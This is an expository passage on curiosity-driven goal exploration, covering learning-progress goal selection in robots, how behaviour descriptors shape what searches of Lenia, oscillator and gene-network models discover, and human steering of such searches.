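An explorer that chooses goals by learning progress can miss good opportunities. An object that the robot has never managed to move scores zero, just like a block that is bolted down, even if one lucky touch would be enough to start learning. These explorers therefore still pick some goals at random.

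People seem to choose activities in a similar way. *Curiosity and Metacognition* describes a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues in which participants chose freely among tasks. The participants used information about their own competence to avoid easy tasks, and models that included learning progress fitted their choices best.

### SAGG-RIAC

Baranes and Oudeyer used competence progress in SAGG-RIAC (Self-Adaptive Goal Generation – Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity), the system behind their four-legged walker and fishing-rod experiments. Its predecessor, RIAC, was knowledge-based. It rated each region of the robot's sensory and motor space by how fast prediction errors were falling and sent the robot to regions where they were falling quickly.

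RIAC needs enough samples in each region to compare them, so it works only up to about nine or ten control dimensions. Halving each of ten dimensions gives 1,024 regions, and halving each of 32 gives more than four billion. RIAC also wastes trials on redundant commands.

SAGG-RIAC measures progress in the space of effects, which usually has far fewer dimensions than the space of motor parameters. Its upper level picks a goal, favouring kinds of goals that the robot has been getting better at reaching. Its lower level searches for motor parameters that achieve the goal. The algorithm then uses the result to update its estimate of the robot's competence at that kind of goal. Baranes and Oudeyer also had the robot return to a rest position before its movements, as infants sometimes do when reaching, so that it had fewer starting situations to learn.

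In tests on a redundant arm, the walker and the fishing rod, choosing goals by competence progress was significantly more efficient than choosing them at random, and also beat several standard methods that explore motor commands directly. The robot moved on to harder goals over time and discovered which parts of its goal space it could learn to reach.

### The humanoid robot and its joysticks

Forestier and colleagues made the choice of goals much harder in their 2017 experiment. Their humanoid robot moved its left arm for five seconds at a time, using eight motor parameters for each of the arm's four joints, or 32 in total. It could reach two joysticks. The left one controlled nothing, and the right one steered Ergo, a second robot that worked like a toy crane and could push a tennis ball around an arena. The ball turned on a ring of lights when it moved fast, and it triggered a sound when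 it touched the arena's border, with a pitch that depended on the ball's position. So to make light or sound, the robot had to move the right joystick with its hand in a way that made Ergo hit the ball.

The program treated the hand, two joysticks, Ergo, ball, light and sound as seven objects of equal standing, and did not mark the joysticks as tools. There were also eight distractors that the robot could not influence. Two moved at random, like a cat and dog playing together, and the other six never moved, including a toy and a red button that were out of reach. The outcome of each trial recorded the state of all 15 objects at ten moments, 310 numbers in total. A goal was a complete trajectory for one object, and many goals were impossible, such as swinging the hand from side to side very quickly.

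The robot picked an object and then sampled a random trajectory for it. The researchers compared four ways of picking the object, plus a control without goals. Each run lasted 5,000 trials and took about ten hours.

| Condition | Rule for choosing | Runs | Found light and sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements | no goals, random motor parameters | 1 | no |
| Ball only | always the ball | 3 | no |
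| Fixed curriculum | hand, left joystick, right joystick, Ergo, ball, light, sound, for one seventh of the run each | 3 | no |
| Random object | all 15 objects equally likely | 3 | yes |
| Learning progress | mostly objects with positive recent progress | 3 | yes |

Robots that moved at random covered the space of hand positions well but achieved very little with the other objects. The ball-only robots did no better than these in any goal space, because they kept aiming for the ball before they had learned to reach a joystick. Results on the fixed curriculum varied from run to run. Some robots discovered the next object before their time on the current one ran out, but the others explored poorly from then on.

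The learning-progress robots measured their improvement by comparing attempts at similar goals. After trying a goal g, the robot looked up its attempt at the most similar earlier goal and calculated

r = R(g, c, θ, o) − R(g, c′, θ′, o′),

where c′, θ′ and o′ belong to the earlier attempt. The robot thus scored both outcomes against the current goal and subtracted the old score from the new one. For an object that never moves, the two scores are equal and r is exactly zero. The robot kept a running average of r for each object. One time in five it picked an object at random, and otherwise it drew from the objects whose average was positive. The averages stayed at zero for objects that the robot had not yet learned to control, and the robot's focus moved from easier objects to harder ones.

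Picking objects at random nevertheless worked about as well, even though 8 of the 15 objects were distractors. Accidental contacts help explain this. In the random-object runs, the hand hit the left joystick in about 10% of trials that used random movements or aimed for a hand trajectory. Those trials almost never reached the right joystick, but about 5% of trials aimed at the left joystick did. Trials aimed at the right joystick moved Ergo about 15% of the time. An explorer that practises with every intermediate object often enough will therefore discover each object in the chain, whatever rule it uses to choose goals.

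The learning-progress rule also favored objects with more progress only mildly. It weighted each eligible object by exp(s), where s is that object's share of the total progress. If no average is negative, s lies between 0 and 1, so the most promising object is at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to be picked as any other eligible one. For the four objects in the example above, this formula would give the slider 51% of the trials and the wandering cat 25%, while strict proportionality would give them 83% and 11%.

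With three runs per condition, the experiment could not have detected a modest advantage for either rule. The random-movement control had only one run. The contrast with the ball-only robots is more convincing because it was so large.

### What the larger 2022 experiment changed

Learning progress has a clearer advantage in the journal version. Forestier and colleagues repeated the robot experiment with 20,000 trials per run and many more runs: 23 with learning progress, 16 with random objects, 12 on the fixed curriculum, and 6 each for the ball-only and random-movement conditions. They kept the 15 objects and the 310-dimensional outcome but reduced the motor parameters from 32 to 20. The table shows the percentage of cells in each goal space that the median run reached.

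| Goal space | Random movements | Ball only | Fixed curriculum | Random object | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left joystick | 4.7 | 3.3 | 26 | 18 | 22 |
| Right joystick | 0.9 | 0.4 | 17 | 11 | 18 |
| Ergo | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Ball | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Light | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Sound | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.8 |

Robots that chose goals by learning progress did significantly better than those that chose at random for both joysticks, the ball, light and sound, but not for the hand or Ergo. The light and sound scales each have 1,000 cells, so 0.1% is a single cell, presumably "off". For sound, the median learning-progress robot reached 28 cells, against 11 with random choice. Robots choosing at random still found every link in the chain, and the gap between the two rules is small compared with the gap between either one and the ball-only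 robots. The researchers also changed the motor parameters, the length of the runs and how the robot varied old movements, so the extra runs may not be the only reason the result changed.

In a simulation in the same paper, a virtual arm could use sticks to pick up toys, but 10 of the 15 objects were distractors it could not control. After 100,000 trials, the median run using learning progress had moved one of the sticks to 61% of the cells in its space, compared with 36% under random choice. When the researchers removed the distractors, the two rules performed about equally well. Learning progress helped here because it kept the arm from wasting trials on objects it could not control, so it should add little where most goals are achievable.

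Wider coverage did not always bring much better control. In a Minecraft world where an agent had to find a pickaxe, break blocks and push a cart, choosing goals by learning progress increased coverage in every goal space. When the researchers then gave the trained agents specific targets, the median agent using learning progress reached 45% of the pickaxe targets, compared with 40% for random choice. For the cart targets, the figures were 11% and 9%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

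The real robot's progress score for its own hand also stayed high for the whole run, because each goal was a full trajectory and there was always another hand movement to learn. A learning progress score does not show whether a robot is making endless small improvements in a familiar skill or improvements that lead to new skills.

### Predicting progress for goals written in words

All these methods measure progress by attempting the same or similar goals more than once. That is practical with 15 objects, but an agent whose goals are sentences may face thousands and never try most of them. In 2025, Gaven and colleagues introduced MAGELLAN, an agent design that predicts learning progress instead. According to *Curiosity and Metacognition*, it uses a large language model as a source of knowledge, tracks what the agent can do and how much it could still improve, and selects goals that look useful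 and achievable.

Prediction lets an agent use its experience with one goal to estimate its progress on another. If the agent is rapidly getting better at "pick up the red cup", that is some evidence that it will also improve at "pick up the blue cup", and a language model can be used to identify the two goals as related. The prediction concerns the agent's own improvement, whereas asking a language model which goals sound interesting does not. The prediction can still be wrong, and an agent that never tries a goal it has rejected will not discover the mistake.

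### Whether intrinsic rewards lead to exploration at all

When an intrinsic reward leads to poor results in an experiment, it can be unclear whether the cause is the reward or the algorithm that tried to maximise it. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) avoid this problem by asking whether an agent that maximised its intrinsic reward perfectly would collect the most informative evidence available.

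The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine shows whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches off its display. In play mode, the display stays on and responds to button presses with digits and colours, following a partly random rule that the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

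Viteri and colleagues say that one way of acting explores better than another if its records could be used to simulate the other's records, but not the reverse. By this standard, inspecting is better exploration than playing. An agent that inspected knows the rule, so it can simulate the display. An agent that played can't reliably reproduce the answer that inspection would have given. Even after a thousand silent steps, the alarm may ring on the next one, so in the worst case the agent can only guess the answer.

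Several well-known rewards favour play. The display keeps producing varied observations, so the count-based novelty reward 1/√(n + 1) makes every optimal agent skip inspection once the scoring period reaches 64 steps. A reward for surprising observations has the same effect because the random colours are unpredictable. Empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions influence what it later observes, favours play because the buttons control the digits.

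Information gain, the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in, leads the agent to inspect whenever it discounts later rewards. Viteri and colleagues also prove more generally that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each a non-zero probability, the strategy that explores better always has the higher total information gain. This can fail with infinitely many worlds. In the alarm example, both modes yield two bits in total if the agent waits forever and does not discount later rewards, because a long silence gradually convinces the agent that the alarm won't ring.

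Rewarding every change of belief can also mislead an agent. Suppose it doesn't know four independent yes-or-no facts, which gives 16 equally likely worlds. It can learn all four facts at once, or learn three one at a time and never learn the fourth. One reward that Viteri and colleagues tested adds up the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities. Learning all four at once earns 15/16 + 15/16 = 1.875. Each single fact rules out half of the remaining worlds and earns 1, so learning three in turn earns 3. The agent therefore prefers to learn less, because splitting the learning into more steps earns a higher total reward.

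Learning progress also rewards steps along the way. If an explorer added up every change in its competence on a fixed set of goals, including losses, the total would depend only on where it started and finished, so it could not gain by losing a skill and relearning it. Rules that ignore negative progress, like the one on the humanoid robot, lose this safeguard. Viteri and colleagues don't analyse competence progress, so it is unclear how much this matters. Their alarm example also depends on a permanent choice. An explorer that can restart its subject system before each trial would lose some trials, but it could still get the answer by inspecting the alarm next time.

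In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) judge intrinsic rewards by how closely the resulting behaviour resembles an animal's. They trained agents in a simulated fruit fly's body with 20 different intrinsic rewards and no external reward. Every tenth of a second, an agent chose one of seven actions, such as walking forward, turning or grooming. They then compared the agents' turns with those of nine real flies walking on a ball, and the agents' internal activity with recordings from fly brains. Some rewards produced agents that never turned in this test, or turned in only one direction.

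The closest match overall was DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), a competence-based method in which an agent learns behaviours that an observer could tell apart by the situations they lead to. DIAYN does poorly by Viteri and colleagues' standard. They built a small world with five states and one unknown fact, and showed that an agent maximising the DIAYN reward would check that fact at most half the time.

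## How the choice of descriptor decides what can be discovered

A goal explorer compares outcomes only through its behaviour descriptor. If two outcomes have the same descriptor, they count as the same result, however different they look to a person. The explorer can therefore look for variety only along the dimensions that its descriptor records. Other kinds of variety may turn up, but only by accident.

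### The same outcomes under two descriptors

Suppose a system produces black-and-white images on an 8 by 8 grid, and six experiments give the images in the table. One descriptor is the number of black cells. Another is a pair of numbers, the count of colour changes between neighbouring cells along the rows and the count down the columns.

| Image | Black cells | Changes along rows | Changes down columns |
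|---|---|---|---|
| Left half black | 32 | 8 | 0 |
| Top half black | 32 | 0 | 8 |
| Two diagonally opposite quarters black | 32 | 8 | 8 |
| Vertical stripes, one cell wide | 32 | 56 | 0 |
| Horizontal stripes, one cell wide | 32 | 0 | 56 |
| Checkerboard | 32 | 56 | 56 |

The explorer has found one outcome six times if we count black cells, but six different outcomes if we count colour changes. The reverse case is just as easy to build. Suppose there are seven images, the first with only its leftmost column black, the second with its leftmost two, and so on up to seven. The number of black cells runs from 8 to 56, but every image has 8 colour changes along the rows and none down the columns.

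The descriptor also affects where the search goes next. An explorer that counts black cells can aim for 10 or 50 of them, but it cannot set a checkerboard as a goal. If a checkerboard appears by chance, it has the same count as every other half-black image in the history, so the explorer is no more likely to build on it than on the others. An explorer that counts colour changes can aim for the checkerboard's counts, 56 and 56, and work towards them from the nearest image it has.

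Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020), in *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*, found the same effect in Lenia, the cellular automaton whose patterns Chan had catalogued by hand. They gave each explorer one of five descriptors, some hand-made and some learned, then measured every explorer's discoveries with all five. Each explorer's discoveries were diverse under its own descriptor but showed little diversity under the other four.

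### Descriptors chosen by hand

For a robot arm, the choice is often obvious: if the task is to move a ball, the ball's final position is a good descriptor. In chemistry it is harder to know in advance what to measure. Grizou and colleagues (2020) built a robot that mixed oil droplets, which serve as simple models of early cells, and reported a new droplet behaviour. Reinke and colleagues describe the system as a simple goal exploration process that automated the discovery of diverse droplet patterns. However, the robot varied only a few inputs and compared outcomes using a few hand-chosen measurements, which Reinke and colleagues report as a major limit of the system.

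Laboratory work also limits the number of experiments, because each one takes time and material. Reinke and colleagues kept their searches of Lenia to 5,000 runs so that the method could later work on a robot of this kind. With so few trials, a badly chosen descriptor does more harm than it would in a fast simulation.

Hand-made descriptors can also summarise an entire simulated world. Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, searched Flow-Lenia, a variant of Lenia in which the total amount of matter stays constant. Each bit of matter carries its own settings for the update rule, so patterns that follow different rules can meet, compete and mutate on one grid. The descriptor had seven numbers:

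- Evolutionary activity rises whenever one version of the rule gains ground. At regular intervals, the program squares each version's gain in its share of the matter and adds up the squares. A version that grows from 10% to 30% adds 0.2² = 0.04, and a version that shrinks adds nothing.
- The size of the simulation's video file stands in for complexity, because repetitive videos compress well.
- Five entropy values measure how evenly the matter lies across the grid at the end of the run, each at a different resolution.

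Each world ran for 10,000 steps on a 256 by 256 grid. To measure coverage, the researchers divided each of the seven dimensions into five intervals, which gives 78,125 bins. The goal explorer reached 576 of them and random search reached 205. The average distance between two worlds in the descriptor space was 0.874 for the goal explorer and 0.476 for random search.

Michel and colleagues also watched videos of the worlds the goal explorer found. In some, one version of the rule gradually took over all the matter. In others, matter gathered in dense clumps like bacterial colonies, or larger patterns appeared to consume smaller ones. The researchers say that random search would have left such dynamics hidden. Their results don't quite establish this, because they measure how much of the descriptor space each method covered, and the researchers don't report looking for feeding or colonies in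 the random runs. Random search covered less of the space, but it might still have produced a few worlds of each kind.

A second experiment shows that exploration with a narrow descriptor can produce variety that the descriptor doesn't measure. The researchers placed all the matter in one corner of a grid with walls and passages, and used its centre of mass at the end of the run as the descriptor. Across 2,000 trials, goal exploration moved matter to more places, and farther from the corner, than random search did. In the videos, some patterns travelled directly, one turned inside a corridor, and some large patterns broke into small, fast pieces that could get through narrow gaps. The centre of mass doesn't record any of these differences. They presumably appeared because reaching different places required different ways of moving. If so, there would have been much less variety in an open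 space.

A descriptor may also stop working when conditions change. Michel and colleagues picked 40 varied worlds from the first experiment and reran each at six grid sizes and seven durations, for a total of 1,680 runs. On the largest grid, which was six times as wide as the original, several worlds formed coherent structures bigger than the entire original grid. These structures may be temporary, since even the longest runs may have been too short for worlds of that size to settle. But as the grids grew, the coarsest entropy measures became almost the same in every run, so a new search at that scale would need different measures to tell the worlds apart.

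Video size has a different weakness, because it doesn't separate intricate organisation from disorder. In these longer runs, matter often began in rapid motion, settled into large stable patterns and then broke up into chaotic fragments. The stable patterns compressed well, but the chaotic stages before and after them did not. A large file can therefore mean either intricacy or chaos, and a search for a wide range of video sizes will collect both.

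Like goal exploration, quality-diversity search needs a descriptor, as well as a measure of quality. Faldor and Cully applied it to Lenia in 2024. *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance* notes that the results of MAP-Elites, which keeps the best performer in each cell of a behaviour space, depend on how that space was defined beforehand. AURORA, a related method, can use a space that isn't hand-coded. Michel and colleagues compared goal exploration only with random search, so their figures don't show whether it finds more than quality-diversity search in systems like Lenia.

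### Descriptors learned from outcomes

A researcher can let a neural network derive a descriptor from examples instead of choosing the measurements. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each input, such as an image, into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from that list. Training reduces the reconstruction error, so the list comes to hold the information that best distinguishes the training examples. An explorer can then use the list as a descriptor.

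Péré, Sigaud and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration*, tested this on a simulated arm with seven joints and 21 motor parameters. The arm could pick up and move a ball. Before exploration, the program received 70 by 70 pixel images of the ball in random positions. It trained an autoencoder or a similar method on these images, then used the resulting encoding as both descriptor and goal space. A second version of the task replaced the ball with an arrow that could also rotate.

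The researchers knew the ball's true position, so they could judge each explorer by how evenly it had covered the places the arm could reach. Nearly all the learned descriptors did about as well as the true coordinates or better, and much better than random movements. The exception was an elaborate autoencoder that did poorly in both tasks. In example runs, an explorer using a variational autoencoder, a common type that tends to produce smoother descriptions, found around 2,400 movements that shifted the ball, compared with around 1,600 for an explorer using the true coordinates.

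A learned descriptor can work better than the correct one. Péré and colleagues found that descriptors with ten dimensions often worked better than descriptors with two, the number needed to give a ball's position. They attribute this to unreachable goals. The training images showed the ball anywhere in a square, but the arm could reach only the circle inside it. Attempting impossible goals can still extend an explorer's range. Adding dimensions puts more goals out of reach, because a circle fills 79% of the square around it, while the ten-dimensional equivalent of a circle fills only 0.25% of the surrounding cube. The drawback was that the results were biased towards the edge of the circle.

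These descriptors still reflected human choices. The training images showed only the ball or the arrow, not the arm itself, so the autoencoder had little else to encode. If the images had also shown a moving object that the arm could not control, the learned goal space would probably have included that object's position. Péré and colleagues suggest that such environments would require separate goal spaces for separate objects, or a rule that favours goals on which the explorer is making progress. They cite no test of this for learned descriptors. In a follow-up that Reinke and colleagues cite, Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2018) studied "disentangled" goal spaces, whose dimensions are meant to capture different properties of the scene.

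### Hand-made and learned descriptors on Lenia

Lenia has no known equivalent of the ball's true coordinates, so Reinke and colleagues compared searches using several descriptors with random search. Each run started from a 256 by 256 image and seven settings of the update rule, and the descriptor summarised the final image after 200 steps. Every search had 5,000 runs, the first 1,000 of them random, and the researchers repeated each search ten times.

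The researchers were particularly interested in "animals", meaning connected patterns that stay localised. Most other living patterns spread across the whole grid. Starting images of random noise usually grow into these spreading patterns, so the program used small neural networks to draw more structured starting images. This made animals easier to find with every method, including random search.

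| Search | Descriptor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | none | less diverse overall than searches with hand-made or trained descriptors |
| Hand-made | five measurements, such as total activity and asymmetry | fewer kinds of animal than the trained descriptors, but equally diverse non-animals |
| Pretrained | an autoencoder trained on 558 patterns, half of them animals from Chan's catalogue | diverse animals and non-animals |
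| Trained during the search | an autoencoder trained only on the explorer's own discoveries | about the same as pretrained |
| Untrained | the same kind of network with random weights | no better than random search |

The explorer that trained its own autoencoder is the most interesting case, because it needed no catalogue of known animals. The explorer started the autoencoder with random weights and retrained it at regular intervals. Half of each training batch came from the latest experiments and half from earlier ones. After each round, the explorer recalculated the descriptors of every pattern in its history, so that old and new patterns remained comparable.

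Reinke and colleagues explain the difference between hand-made and trained descriptors by the fact that autoencoders reproduce the general shape of an image better than its fine detail. Animals differ mostly in shape, while patterns that fill the grid differ mostly in detail. The trained descriptors therefore spread animals over a wide area of the goal space, so more goals fell among them, even though the autoencoder was not trained to find animals. The hand-made descriptors put the animals in a few nearby clusters and left much more of the space to other patterns.

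The researchers needed another descriptor to compare the searches. They trained a separate autoencoder on 42,500 patterns from all their experiments, added the five hand-made measurements, and divided each of the 13 dimensions into seven intervals. This gives about 97 billion bins, far more than 5,000 runs can fill, so the score mainly reflects how many runs produced something distinguishable from the rest. Eight of the 13 dimensions came from an autoencoder, which may have favoured the explorers that used one. But the other five were the same measurements that the hand-made explorer had targeted, and it still scored lower.

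Random search tried the most diverse starting images and settings. The explorers with good descriptors tried a narrower range but obtained a wider range of outcomes, as expected given the redundancy among interventions.

### When a random descriptor is good enough

Untrained networks don't always fail. Falk, Roach and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity-driven search for novel non-equilibrium behaviors*, used goal exploration on the Kuramoto model, a standard model of oscillators that influence one another. Each oscillator has a phase θ, its current position in its cycle. In the simplest version, the phases change according to

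dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + (K/N) · Σⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ),

where ωᵢ is the oscillator's natural speed, N is the number of oscillators and K is the strength of their influence on one another. When K is small, they drift independently. Above a critical value, which is about 0.16 for the speeds used here and a very large N, they begin to synchronise. Someone who draws K at random between 0 and 1 will mostly see synchronised behaviour.

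The explorer trained an autoencoder on recordings of 33 oscillators and drew goals from the learned space. For each goal, it took the nearest stored trial and varied its coupling strength, K. Over time it sampled small values of K more often and so collected more of the rarer, unsynchronised behaviour. In a version with two identical populations of oscillators, it concentrated on the narrow range of settings that produces "chimeras", in which one population is synchronised and the other is not.

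Falk and colleagues also replaced the trained autoencoder with simpler methods, all of which beat random sampling of the parameters. In the model with one population, the best was a random projection, which combines the measurements using fixed random weights. The researchers infer that the recordings already had enough structure for a random mixture to separate the behaviours.

Reinke and colleagues found the opposite with random networks on Lenia, and differences in how the data were prepared may explain part of this. Before computing any descriptor, Falk and colleagues removed the average rotation of all the oscillators and grouped the measurements so that it didn't matter which oscillator was which. These steps discard differences that a physicist would regard as irrelevant, so they had already done much of the descriptor design by hand. The raw images of Lenia had no comparable preparation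 to make a random mixture informative.

### A growing hierarchy of descriptors

An explorer can use more than one descriptor. Forestier and colleagues gave their humanoid robot a separate goal space for each object on its table, but the experimenters had to know what the objects were. Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer designed HOLMES, a system that creates its own goal spaces as discoveries accumulate.

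HOLMES starts with one autoencoder for all patterns. When this network stops improving, the program divides the patterns into groups and trains a new autoencoder for each group. The groups can divide again later, so the descriptors form a tree. An autoencoder trained only on localised patterns can use all its numbers to describe how they differ from one another, because it doesn't have to distinguish them from stripes or spots. To set a goal, the explorer first picks one of the current descriptors and then a target within it.

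The researchers call this *meta-diversity search* because it looks for a variety of descriptors as well as variety within each. The tree still depends on earlier choices. Every branch learns from the same kind of image and uses the same kind of network, so a property that the images don't show cannot become a dimension anywhere in the tree. *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance* points out that updating the hierarchy takes heavy computation, which makes it hard for a person to interact with the search as it runs.

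The evidence for HOLMES also comes from a single system. In a published NeurIPS review of the paper (2020), one reviewer praised the architecture for making diversity search more controllable, but wanted a test in at least one other domain, "ideally functional", before recommending the paper more strongly. "Functional" presumably means that the discovered patterns do something useful.

### Letting a person steer

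A search can find diverse patterns that nobody cares about, so several researchers have added human preferences to the search. In HOLMES, a user can score the branches of the tree without having to write down what makes a pattern interesting, and the explorer then draws more goals from the branches with high scores. The experimenters tested this with a simulated user who preferred one broad type of pattern, and they report that very little feedback was enough to redirect the search. A real user's preferences may not be perfectly consistent, as the simulated user's were.

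Falk and colleagues used a similar idea on a model with ten populations of oscillators and 100 adjustable couplings. Trying three values for every coupling would take about 5 × 10⁴⁷ simulations. An unguided search found several interesting behaviours, but most of them involved only one population, and the researchers had already seen those in a smaller model. They clustered the discoveries and gave each cluster a probability of acceptance based on how much it involved several populations at once. A second search, which learned a new descriptor using only outcomes that passed this filter, found many behaviours in which several populations moved together in regular or chaotic patterns. The researchers identified these behaviours by looking at example runs.

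*Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance* has the user state an explicit constraint, such as the proportion of active pixels in the final image. The program then labels every stored result as inside or outside the wanted range. When the explorer looks for the nearest trial, it searches the whole history half of the time and only the trials inside the range the other half. If the user changes the constraint, the program relabels the history and continues, so earlier experiments remain usable.

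The researchers tested this on Gray-Scott and Lenia, again targeting images with 60% to 70% active pixels. Plain goal exploration had already found a larger share of these than random sampling. Steering produced them in 13.66% of trials in Gray-Scott and 19.46% in Lenia, about 2.6 and 1.7 times the shares under plain goal exploration. In Gray-Scott, finding one acceptable image took 3.0 seconds on average with steering and 6.6 with plain goal exploration.

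Steering could have produced many near-copies of one acceptable image, so the researchers also measured diversity within the wanted range, using 13 texture statistics that were not part of the explorer's descriptor. The steered search found more variety there than the other methods, and its overall diversity was close to that of the same search without steering. The target stayed fixed in these tests, so they don't show how well the method serves a person whose interests change during the search. The user must also be able to express their preference as a measurement, which is hard to do for a preference like "looks alive".

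### Descriptors from language and vision models

Large pretrained models offer a way to include such preferences. A vision-language model is trained on captioned pictures and represents both pictures and captions as lists of numbers, with a picture close to a caption that fits it. An explorer can use the numbers for a picture of a pattern as that pattern's descriptor. Two patterns then count as different if they differ in ways that tend to affect how people caption pictures. A person can also specify a target by typing a sentence.

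*Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance* describes two systems that use pretrained models. ASAL can search either for a wide range of patterns or for settings that produce patterns matching a given image or prompt. OMNI uses its model to select tasks that are interesting enough to learn. The paper argues that OMNI's criteria for interesting tasks come from existing data and are hard to adapt to a particular user. Neither system was built to let a person redirect the search quickly.

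The reliance on existing data is a more serious problem for discovering unforeseen abilities. These models have learned distinctions that people already make in words and pictures. They may separate a spiral from a honeycomb very well, yet treat two unfamiliar patterns as the same because no caption in their data distinguishes them. A hand-made measurement such as entropy doesn't have this weakness, but it misses most of what a person would notice. Exploring language models involves a related choice about how to turn a task or an answer into numbers.

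### Does the experimenter build the discovery in?

One objection is that such searches only return what the experimenter put into them. Someone who measures evolutionary activity will find worlds with varied evolutionary activity, and someone who uses a shape-sensitive network will find varied shapes. The discoveries would then reflect the observer's choices more than the system's properties.

Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer accept much of this. They argue that there is no single true measure of interesting diversity, because what counts as interesting depends on who is observing and why. They therefore learn many descriptors and let the observer choose among them. *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance* also concedes that its general-purpose descriptor "irremediably biases" the diversity found. Learned descriptors also introduce bias, because people still choose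 the training images, the type of network and how the data is prepared.

This does the most damage to claims about how much diversity an explorer found. The statement "the goal explorer found 2.8 times as much as random search" is true of Flow-Lenia with seven particular measures, each divided into five intervals, and another set of measures would give another ratio. Researchers can make such a comparison more convincing by scoring the results on something the explorer didn't aim for, as the study of steering did with its texture statistics. Péré and colleagues had an even better measure, because the position of a ball is uncontroversial.

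A claim that a particular behaviour exists is much safer, because anyone can rerun the settings and see whether the behaviour appears, even if the descriptor led the explorer there. For example, Falk and colleagues found a behaviour they call a "chiral breather" while exploring a model with three populations of oscillators and ten parameters. The oscillators within each population moved in step. Two populations also moved together, while the third kept a different rhythm, so the whole system repeatedly drifted into and out of step. The researchers had not seen this behaviour described before.

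They then derived it for a simpler model with two populations, each perfectly in step. Let ψ be the phase difference between the populations, K the strength of the influence each has on the other, and Δ the difference between the strengths of the influence within them. The model also has a fixed phase offset, α. If both populations influence each other equally, the equation in their paper reduces to

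dψ/dt = −(Δ sin α + 2K cos α sin ψ).

The phase difference can settle only if the right-hand side can reach zero. Since sin ψ lies between −1 and 1, this requires |Δ sin α| ≤ 2K |cos α|. If Δ is too large for this, no value of ψ makes the right-hand side zero, and one population keeps gaining on the other. Simulations with 32 oscillators changed from one behaviour to the other as this analysis predicts. The autoencoder helped the researchers find the breather, but it plays no part in the equation, so it cannot have created the result.

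This kind of check removes the suspicion that a finding is an artefact, but only for one finding at a time. It cannot show that the finding is representative or that the search didn't miss something more important, and it doesn't settle what to call the behaviour. Michel and colleagues, for example, describe a large pattern as "feeding" on a smaller one. The movement of matter is reproducible in the simulation, but calling it feeding is their interpretation.

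Claims that a system *cannot* do something are the weakest. Reinke and colleagues' descriptors used only the final image of each Lenia run, so two runs that end with the same image count as the same outcome, even if one pattern moved into place and the other stood still. Thousands of runs could therefore fill the goal space without giving any evidence about how well Lenia's patterns can move. Before treating a failed search as evidence that a system lacks an ability, a researcher should take or build a system known to have it and check that the descriptor can tell that system apart from one that doesn't.

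## What goal exploration found in gene networks

Choosing a descriptor is easier for a gene network than for Lenia. Most simulated networks settle into a steady state or a regular cycle, so an explorer can compare experiments by where they end. Etcheverry and colleagues searched 30 published models for steady states that nobody had built or trained the networks to reach. They then disturbed the networks on the way to those states and checked whether the networks still reached them.

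The study, published in *eLife* in January 2025, uses "gene regulatory network" loosely, to include metabolic networks and networks of interacting proteins. The researchers call the steady states "goal states", but they don't attribute purposes to the networks. "End states" is less likely to be confused with the explorer's target goals.

### A gene network as a set of equations

A model of a gene network has one differential equation for each molecule. The equation gives the rate at which that molecule's level changes, given the current levels of all the molecules. Suppose two genes repress each other, and let x and y be the levels of their proteins:

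dx/dt = 4/(1 + y²) − x

dy/dt = 4/(1 + x²) − y

The first term in each equation is production, which falls as the other protein accumulates, and the second is decay. The levels stop changing when both right-hand sides are zero. This switch has two stable end states, (3.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 3.73), and the protein that starts higher ends higher. An experimenter can therefore choose between the two outcomes by setting the starting levels, without changing the equations.

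Other networks have far more end states. Suppose proteins A and B bind to form a complex C, which can fall apart again, and let a, b and c be their levels:

da/dt = db/dt = c − ab

dc/dt = ab − c

The levels settle when ab = c. From (2, 2, 0) they settle at (1, 1, 1), and from (6, 6, 0) they settle at (2, 2, 4). The reaction neither makes nor destroys protein, so a + c and b + c stay constant. Each pair of totals has its own end state, so the possible end states form a continuous range. Some starting states are redundant, since (2, 2, 0), (0, 0, 2) and every mixture of the two lead to (1, 1, 1).

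### Searching for end states

Etcheverry and colleagues took 30 models from BioModels, a public database. In each experiment, the explorer set the starting level of every molecule, from a twentieth of the lowest level in the model's standard run to 20 times the highest. The program then simulated 2,500 seconds and used the final levels of two chosen molecules as the descriptor. The researchers counted each suitable pair of molecules as a separate system, for a total of 432 systems.

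The explorer used the simple memory-based loop and drew goals uniformly from a box somewhat larger than the range of end states found so far.

The researchers measured diversity by drawing a circle of radius 0.05 around each end state and calculating the total area the circles covered. They ran 450 experiments per system with goal exploration and 900 with random search. On average, goal exploration needed about 290 experiments to significantly exceed the diversity that random search reached after 900.

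The advantage over random search varied widely between systems. In some highly redundant systems, goal exploration reached whole regions that random search missed. In others, which had little redundancy, random starting levels already produced well-spread end states, and the two methods did equally well.

The researchers also concluded that most of the systems could reach a surprisingly wide range of end states. This is partly because of how they chose the systems. Before the search, they ran each candidate from 50 random starting points, sorted the end states into a 20 by 20 grid, and dropped any candidate whose end states filled four cells or fewer. The switch described above would have failed this test. They also dropped candidates that often failed to settle, often oscillated, or had end states that covered a tiny range.

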